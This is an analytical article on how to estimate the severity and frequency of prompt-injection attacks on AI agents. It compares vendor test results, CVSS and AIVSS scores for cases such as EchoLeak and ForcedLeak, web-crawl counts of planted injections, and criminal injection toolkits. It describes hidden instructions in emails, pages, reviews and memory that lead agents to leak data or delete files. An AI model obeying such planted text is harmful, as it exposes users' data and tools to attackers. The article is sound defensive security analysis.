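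Anthropic reported no successful browser attacks on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, says that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

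The attacker in these tests controls something the agent reads, and in some tests can also change the attack in response to the agent's behavior. *LivePI* notes that Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes these adaptive attacks on coding, computer-use and browser agents. To adapt, the attacker must be able to watch the agent respond, which an outsider can do only on their own copy of the agent.

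OpenAI's test in the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 makes narrower assumptions: the attacker's text arrives through connectors, and the attacks are ones OpenAI already knew about. VentureBeat explains that the result is a robustness score, so higher is better, whereas a higher attack success rate is worse. Subtracting the score from 100% would give a figure that looks like an attack success rate, but it would still apply to an attacker who reuses known attacks, not one who writes new ones for GPT-5.5.

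Outside tests of Google's models have produced very different attack success rates. The Decoder reports rates of up to 92% in the Gray Swan benchmark for a group of models that includes Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall rate in LivePI was 29.6%. The two tests used different attacks, numbers of tries and entry points, so the lower rate doesn't show that Google made its newer model safer.

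Even the result of a single test can be ambiguous. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that analyzed the Fable 5 card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 tries in each scenario. If 0.41% is the share of individual tries that worked, an attacker who made 200 independent tries would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 tries worked, an attacker who made all 200 would still almost always fail.

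## How access requirements affect severity scores and risk estimates

Many security teams start from a new flaw's CVSS score when deciding how quickly to deal with it. The score combines what an attack requires with the harm it can do, so an attack open to anyone scores higher than one that needs an administrator's password, but the gap in scores is much smaller than the difference in the number of possible attackers.

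### How EchoLeak got its 9.3

Microsoft scored EchoLeak under CVSS version 3.1. The official record, which Lutra Security reproduces, gives a value for each of the eight metrics below. Each value except the one for scope has a fixed weight.

| Metric | Microsoft's value for EchoLeak | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network, so the attacker can be anywhere | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
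| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed, so the harm reaches beyond the flawed component | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High impact | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | Low impact | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | No impact | 0 |

Sophos works through the calculation for a different flaw, and NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, gives the general formula. For EchoLeak, the calculation has four steps:

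1. Combine the three kinds of harm: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568.
2. Convert the result to an impact figure: 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717.
3. Multiply the first four weights to get an exploitability figure: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.
4. Add the two figures, multiply by 1.08 and round up to one decimal place: 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.292, which becomes 9.3.

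The attacker's access affects only the third step. When the scope is changed, requiring low privileges lowers the privileges weight from 0.85 to 0.68, and requiring high privileges lowers it to 0.50. Requiring a user's action lowers the interaction weight from 0.85 to 0.62. The next table varies only these requirements and keeps EchoLeak's impact fixed. Its severity labels come from NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*.

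| What the attack requires | Exploitability | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privileges and no user action | 3.89 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Low privileges | 3.11 | 8.5 | High |
| A user action | 2.84 | 8.2 | High |
| High privileges | 2.29 | 7.6 | High |
| High privileges and a user action | 1.67 | 6.9 | Medium |

The last attack needs administrator rights and a victim's cooperation, yet it keeps about three-quarters of the original score. Its exploitability figure is less than half of EchoLeak's, but the total stays high because the CVSS formula adds exploitability to impact instead of multiplying them. Risk in the everyday sense is the chance of harm times its size, so an attack that nobody is in a position to carry out poses no risk, although it would still get a substantial CVSS score.

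That is a problem only for people who read the score as a measure of risk. FIRST defines the base score as covering the qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users' environments. The number of people who hold the necessary rights and the number who might attack vary from one company to the next, so the base score leaves them out.

Judgments unrelated to access can change a score as much as judgments about access. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a second score for EchoLeak, 7.5, which has the same four access values as Microsoft's but leaves the scope unchanged and records no harm to integrity. Changing the scope alone would have lowered Microsoft's score to 8.2, as would requiring a user action. Both readings of the scope are defensible. Copilot exposed documents held in other Microsoft programs, which supports a changed scope, but those programs belong to the same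 suite as Copilot, which supports an unchanged one.

Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database gave SearchLeak scores of 6.5 and 7.5, which fit the same formula. If the scope is unchanged and the only harm is a serious loss of confidentiality, an attack scores 6.5 if it needs a user action and 7.5 if it doesn't. The disagreement over one click moved SearchLeak from medium to high severity. Its higher score matches EchoLeak's second score, although EchoLeak's attacker didn't need a click.

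### What the access metrics leave out

CVSS counts the privileges the attacker holds before the attack. The agent's privileges affect the score only through the harm they make possible. This works well enough for the Supabase demonstration, where the attacker was an ordinary customer and the agent always had full access to the database. It works less well for the ServiceNow attack, whose effect depended on the privileges of the user who asked the agent about the hostile ticket. The attack scores 8.8 if that user is an administrator (low privileges required, unchanged scope, and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability), but zero if the user has no more rights than the attacker, because the attacker then gains nothing.

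It is also unsettled whether asking an assistant a question counts as user interaction. Microsoft recorded no user interaction for EchoLeak, although the attack required someone to ask Copilot a question. If Microsoft had counted that question, EchoLeak would have scored 8.2 and lost its "critical" label. Disagreements like this are older than AI agents. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) compares the values that Zscaler, a security company, gave its own flaws with the values NVD's analysts gave them. For one flaw, Zscaler entered low privileges and no user interaction. The analysts changed this to no privileges and required interaction, citing "Internet browsing, Link clicking and/or file interaction". If ordinary browsing counts as interaction, asking Copilot about a leave policy arguably does too.

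The base score also doesn't include a success rate. An analyst who considers an injection unreliable can mark the attack complexity as high, which would lower EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 7.5. But the reduction is the same whether the attack works half the time or once in a thousand tries. It is also unclear whether the analyst should consider the chance that a single email succeeds or the chance that a persistent attacker does, which was much higher in the LLMail-Inject contest.

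CVSS can account for one customer's settings through a separate group of environmental metrics, which the customer fills in. If a company had set Copilot to ignore outside mail, only someone with an internal account could have sent the hostile email, so the company could change "privileges required" to low. That would lower its score by 0.8 points, to 8.5, while the possible attackers would shrink from anyone with an email account to the company's own staff.

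Another group of metrics covers conditions that can change over time. Microsoft's full record for EchoLeak lists exploit code as unproven and an official fix as available. The standard weights for those values lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1. News reports usually quoted the 9.3, which does not account for the fix.

### Whether newer scoring systems do better

CVSS version 4.0 adds a metric called "attack requirements". The security company Tenable says it records whether the target must be in a particular condition, such as a file-transfer program that is vulnerable only when a protocol that is off by default is turned on. Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0* says the metric also covers conditions that force an attacker to launch the attack several times. The metric can therefore account for unusual settings and unreliable success, both of which version 3.1 handled badly.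 But its only values are "none" and "present", so a setting that most customers use and one that almost nobody uses would both count as present.

Version 4.0 also divides user interaction into passive and active. Debricked describes an interaction as passive if the user can't reasonably recognize it as part of an attack, and active if an educated user could. By this definition, asking Copilot a question is passive, while accepting an invitation to an unknown SharePoint site, as an early version of EchoLeak required, is active. These categories seem to describe the interactions better than "none" or "required".

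ForcedLeak is a good candidate for the new metrics. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affected organizations using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled, so an analyst could mark an attack requirement as present. The employee's question could count as passive interaction. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives an initial rating of 9.1 and a later one of 9.4. In CVSS 3.1, an attack can score 9.4 if it needs no privileges or user action, leaves scope unchanged, and has high impact on confidentiality and integrity and low impact on availability. In CVSS 4.0, an attack that needs active participation by the user can also score 9.4. Without the version and the full set of values, readers can't tell from ForcedLeak's extra 0.1 over EchoLeak which attack was easier or worse.

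According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the published base score in version 4.0 also assumes the highest severity for current threats and for the customer's environment until somebody enters better information.

OWASP has designed a scoring system specifically for agents, called AIVSS. It starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to ten properties of the agent, among them its autonomy, its tools, its memory and how unpredictable it is. Each property scores 0, 0.5 or 1. If *F* is their sum, the result is

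AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*.

*T* is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 if defenses are weak or absent and falls to 0.67 if they are strong and tested. In one of OWASP's worked examples, a disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the database that a public-relations agent relies on. The attack's CVSS score is 5.8. The agent's properties sum to 7.5, so the AIVSS score is 5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or 8.9.

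| OWASP's example | Attacker's privileges | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's software library takes over the agent's computer | None | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| An agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session | Low | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Malware on a maintenance laptop misleads a water-treatment agent | High | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| An employee poisons the agent's database | High | 5.8 | 8.9 |
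| An outsider gradually shifts an assistant's goals | None | 2.1 | 7.1 |

None of the ten properties concerns the attacker, so access requirements affect the AIVSS score only through the CVSS score, and the formula reduces that effect. When *F* is 7.5 and *T* is 0.97, any difference between two CVSS scores shrinks to 27% of its size. If one attack's CVSS score is 2 points lower because it requires administrator privileges, its AIVSS score is only about half a point lower. The CVSS ratings of the first two examples differ only in the privileges required, and their AIVSS scores are equal.

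The unpredictability property is also questionable for deliberate attacks. An agent that responds differently to the same input scores higher, though an attacker with one chance would prefer an agent that obeys every time. OWASP acknowledges that a flaw in such an agent may take effect only under certain conditions, and that this calls for thinking in probabilities, but the formula doesn't include a probability.

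AIVSS is more useful for choosing a repair. If the score rises far above the CVSS baseline, OWASP advises the owner to restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the original flaw won't reduce the score much. It also advises comparing findings by severity band and ignoring small decimal differences. However, AIVSS puts OWASP's ten worked examples into only two bands, with seven critical and three high, while CVSS spreads them across four, with three critical, three high, three medium and one low.

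*LLM in the Middle* (2025) found something similar when it scored the same threats to language-model systems with CVSS 3.1 and a different OWASP method, the general risk rating. The OWASP method gave the higher severity in most cases and rated six threats critical, while CVSS rated none critical.

CVSS can also produce scores that seem too low. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. Under CVSS 4.0, skills containing prompt injection averaged 3.57, which is in the low band, and those that exposed data averaged 1.84. The paper attributes the low scores for data exposure to static scoring, which misses ways of stealing data that exist only as instructions to the model. Prompt injection as a category has no typical severity, since scores range from these low averages to 9.3 for EchoLeak.

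Other methods show each precondition instead of combining them into a weight. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) draws an attack tree for a system that gives clinical recommendations. To inject a prompt, the attacker must first meet any one of five preconditions for controlling what reaches the model, and can then inject directly or indirectly. A defender can see from the tree that closing one of the five routes leaves the other four open. The paper scores each path with CVSS values borrowed from known flaws in other software, so the accuracy of the scores depends on how closely those flaws resemble the ones in the clinical system.

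The US cybersecurity agency CISA also records its judgments separately. For EchoLeak, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists CISA's entries from June 14, 2025 as no known exploitation, automatable, and total technical impact. "Total" seems too high, since the attack exposed only what Copilot had loaded at the time. But a reader who disagrees with that entry can still use the other two, which a single score would not allow.

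### Attacks that never get a score

A reported problem usually gets a CVSS score only after someone accepts it as a flaw, and vendors differ on what they accept. AWS issued a CVE for a flaw that required the user to trust a project folder first, while Anthropic declined the similar TrustFall report.

These decisions affect any estimate that relies on catalogs of known flaws. The catalogs are most likely to omit attacks that depend on a customer's settings or on earlier consent, such as the one on Supabase, where the database had no bug to fix. A company that checks its agents only against published CVEs could conclude that it has no problem even if its coding agent reads tickets from strangers and has full access to its database.

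### How often attackers try

Severity scores don't measure how many people attempt these attacks. The public web is the easiest place to look for them. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of several snapshots of the Common Crawl web archive, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. It first searched for common injection phrases, then had Gemini judge whether each one fitted the page around it, and finally had people check the results. The first step alone would have been misleading because most matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

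Detections of injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the absolute increase is unknown. Most of the injections it found were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, and Google's example was apparently a website author's experiment. Other injections told agents to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

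Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the missing counts for one snapshot. With their colleagues, they searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million sites. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. They also sorted the injections by who had put them there:

| Who introduced the injection | Injections | Pages | Sites |
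|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| A contributor of hosted content, such as a job advertisement | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user posting a comment or similar text | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Ordinary users account for a very small share of the injections but 28% of the sites. An operator can add one line to the server's settings and have it appear on every page, while a commenter has to post each injection separately. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers.

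Common Crawl probably also underrepresents user-posted content, because it skips sites that require a login, including most social media. In the BrowseSafe++ collection, about a quarter of the attacked pages had the injection in user-generated content. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole web, but a defender who saw only the 1.8% figure might wrongly dismiss the risk of injections in comments.

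Khodayari and colleagues counted 15,387 injections across the archive and two other sources, and most did not have a criminal purpose. They included about 4,000 meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 meant to reveal AI visitors and 1,500 meant to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template told the model to return random numbers. Nearly all the injections bluntly told the model to drop its task, but that result is partly because the team searched for 3,963 phrases of that sort. The search would have missed an injection worded as an ordinary office request, like EchoLeak's.

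The team then ran 5,200 trials to test whether 13 models would follow the injected instructions when asked to summarize pages. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, so that the model could tell a heading from a hidden comment, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Compliance in these trials mostly meant producing a spoiled summary, which is much less serious than data loss.

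### Detections and tools for sale

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) measures the prompts that reach AI systems monitored by Check Point products. Detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts. Detections of short ones stayed roughly level.

Check Point Research interprets the rise in detections as a sign that indirect injection is becoming an operational threat, because long payloads are typical of text that arrives in documents, web pages and tool results. That is plausible, but it is an inference from payload length. The company also notes that prompts grew to include more outside content as agents became more common, so detections could have risen because agents were reading more, even if attackers planted no more injections than before. A detection also shows only that a security product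 noticed an attempt, and the attempt may have had no effect. The company cites the 15,300 planted injections from Khodayari and colleagues' study as support, so that evidence shouldn't be counted twice.

One of its other examples comes from ordinary businesses. Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of "Summarize with AI" links containing hidden instructions. A user who clicked one of these links left a lasting note in their assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. These companies needed only a web page and a click, and they were after recommendations, much like the sellers in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*

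Criminals have begun selling tools for prompt injection. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described advertisements for programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The methods resemble published research, including white text on a white background and invitations that appear on a calendar before anyone accepts them. Some of the products look unfinished, including one that put its instruction in a part of a PDF file that an agent might never process.

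Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and had not seen injected emails used regularly or at scale. It says criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. The advertisements show that somebody hopes to make money from prompt injection, but not how many customers there are or whether any has succeeded. Such a tool also only writes and hides the text for the buyer. The attack still requires the victim to have an agent that reads the message, has access to something valuable and can send it out.

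Each of these measurements covers one stage of an attack:

| Evidence | What it counts | What must still happen before anyone is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Khodayari and colleagues | Text planted on public pages | A useful agent reads it, obeys, and has the access and outlet to do harm |
| Proofpoint | Tools offered for sale | Someone uses them, and the text reaches an agent that obeys |
| Check Point Research | Suspicious text in prompts | The model obeys, and the agent has the access and outlet to do harm |
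| Khodayari and colleagues' trials | Models obeying planted text | The agent has the access and outlet to do harm |

A risk estimate has to combine the stages of an attack. To use invented numbers for the online shop whose agent reads reviews, if strangers post 200 hostile reviews a year, and the agent reads 90% of them and obeys 1% of those it reads, the shop can expect 200 × 0.9 × 0.01, or 1.8, successful injections a year. If the shop also has three administrators, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking it in a given year, and an administrator's attack always works, it can expect 0.003 successful attacks a year from them. Reviews would therefore lead to 600 times as many successful attacks as administrators, even though most hostile reviews fail. For an attack with EchoLeak's impact, the CVSS scores for the two routes would differ by 1.7 points.

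Few real numbers are available for such a calculation, especially for the first stage, but writing it out at least shows which number matters most. If an employee checks replies before the shop posts them, the 1.8 injections may cause no leak, yet any severity score for the model's weakness would stay the same.

### Assuming the worst or counting the attackers

Many security engineers would skip estimating how often models obey injected instructions and design for the worst case. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to assume that anyone who can write to an agent can use its tools, and Google expects to keep defending against attackers indefinitely. A designer who accepts this gives the agent as few rights as possible and doesn't need the estimate.

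Past attacks support that caution, because preconditions have often been eliminated over time, as happened with EchoLeak's click and the database access in early attacks on agent memory. The low number of attacks so far is also weak reassurance if Proofpoint is right that criminals haven't needed them. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more valuable targets and attackers use their own agents to cut costs.

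Others complain that researchers and vendors often assume access that no real attacker would have, and then report the result as a danger to everyone. Evtimov and colleagues raised this objection to tests in which the attacker controls a whole web page, and Torres and colleagues raised it to attacks on memory. Overstating the danger also does harm, because a team that treats every finding as critical can't decide what to fix first, and restrictions make an agent less useful. Companies that sell protection, including Check Point and Proofpoint, benefit when customers worry, although Proofpoint was frank about how little it had seen in real attacks.

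The two positions mostly concern different quantities, so they conflict less than they seem to. The worst-case rule is about what the model will do after it reads hostile text. The designer still has to list who can write that text and what each of them would gain. Under the rule, an administrator who poisons an agent's database gains the use of the agent's tools, but they probably had that access already. Even a designer who assumes the model is completely obedient should therefore rank that attack below one that a stranger submits in a support ticket.

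Someone counting attackers and someone designing for the worst case will disagree about attacks that an outsider could carry out if several things went right. In the Comet attack, the user had to be logged in to the right accounts and summarize the right page while the attacker was watching for the login code. The first person would put that low on the list, while the second would want it fixed before release. It helps to ask who can make each condition true. An attacker can meet some conditions alone, by waiting, paying or trying again, and these should lower an estimate very little. Anyone who noticed the expired domain in ForcedLeak could have bought it, so that attack depended less on luck than it seems to. Other conditions are under the defender's control, such as whether the agent's key gives access to every table or whether an employee approves outgoing mail. These can justify a much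 lower estimate for as long as the defender keeps checking that they hold.
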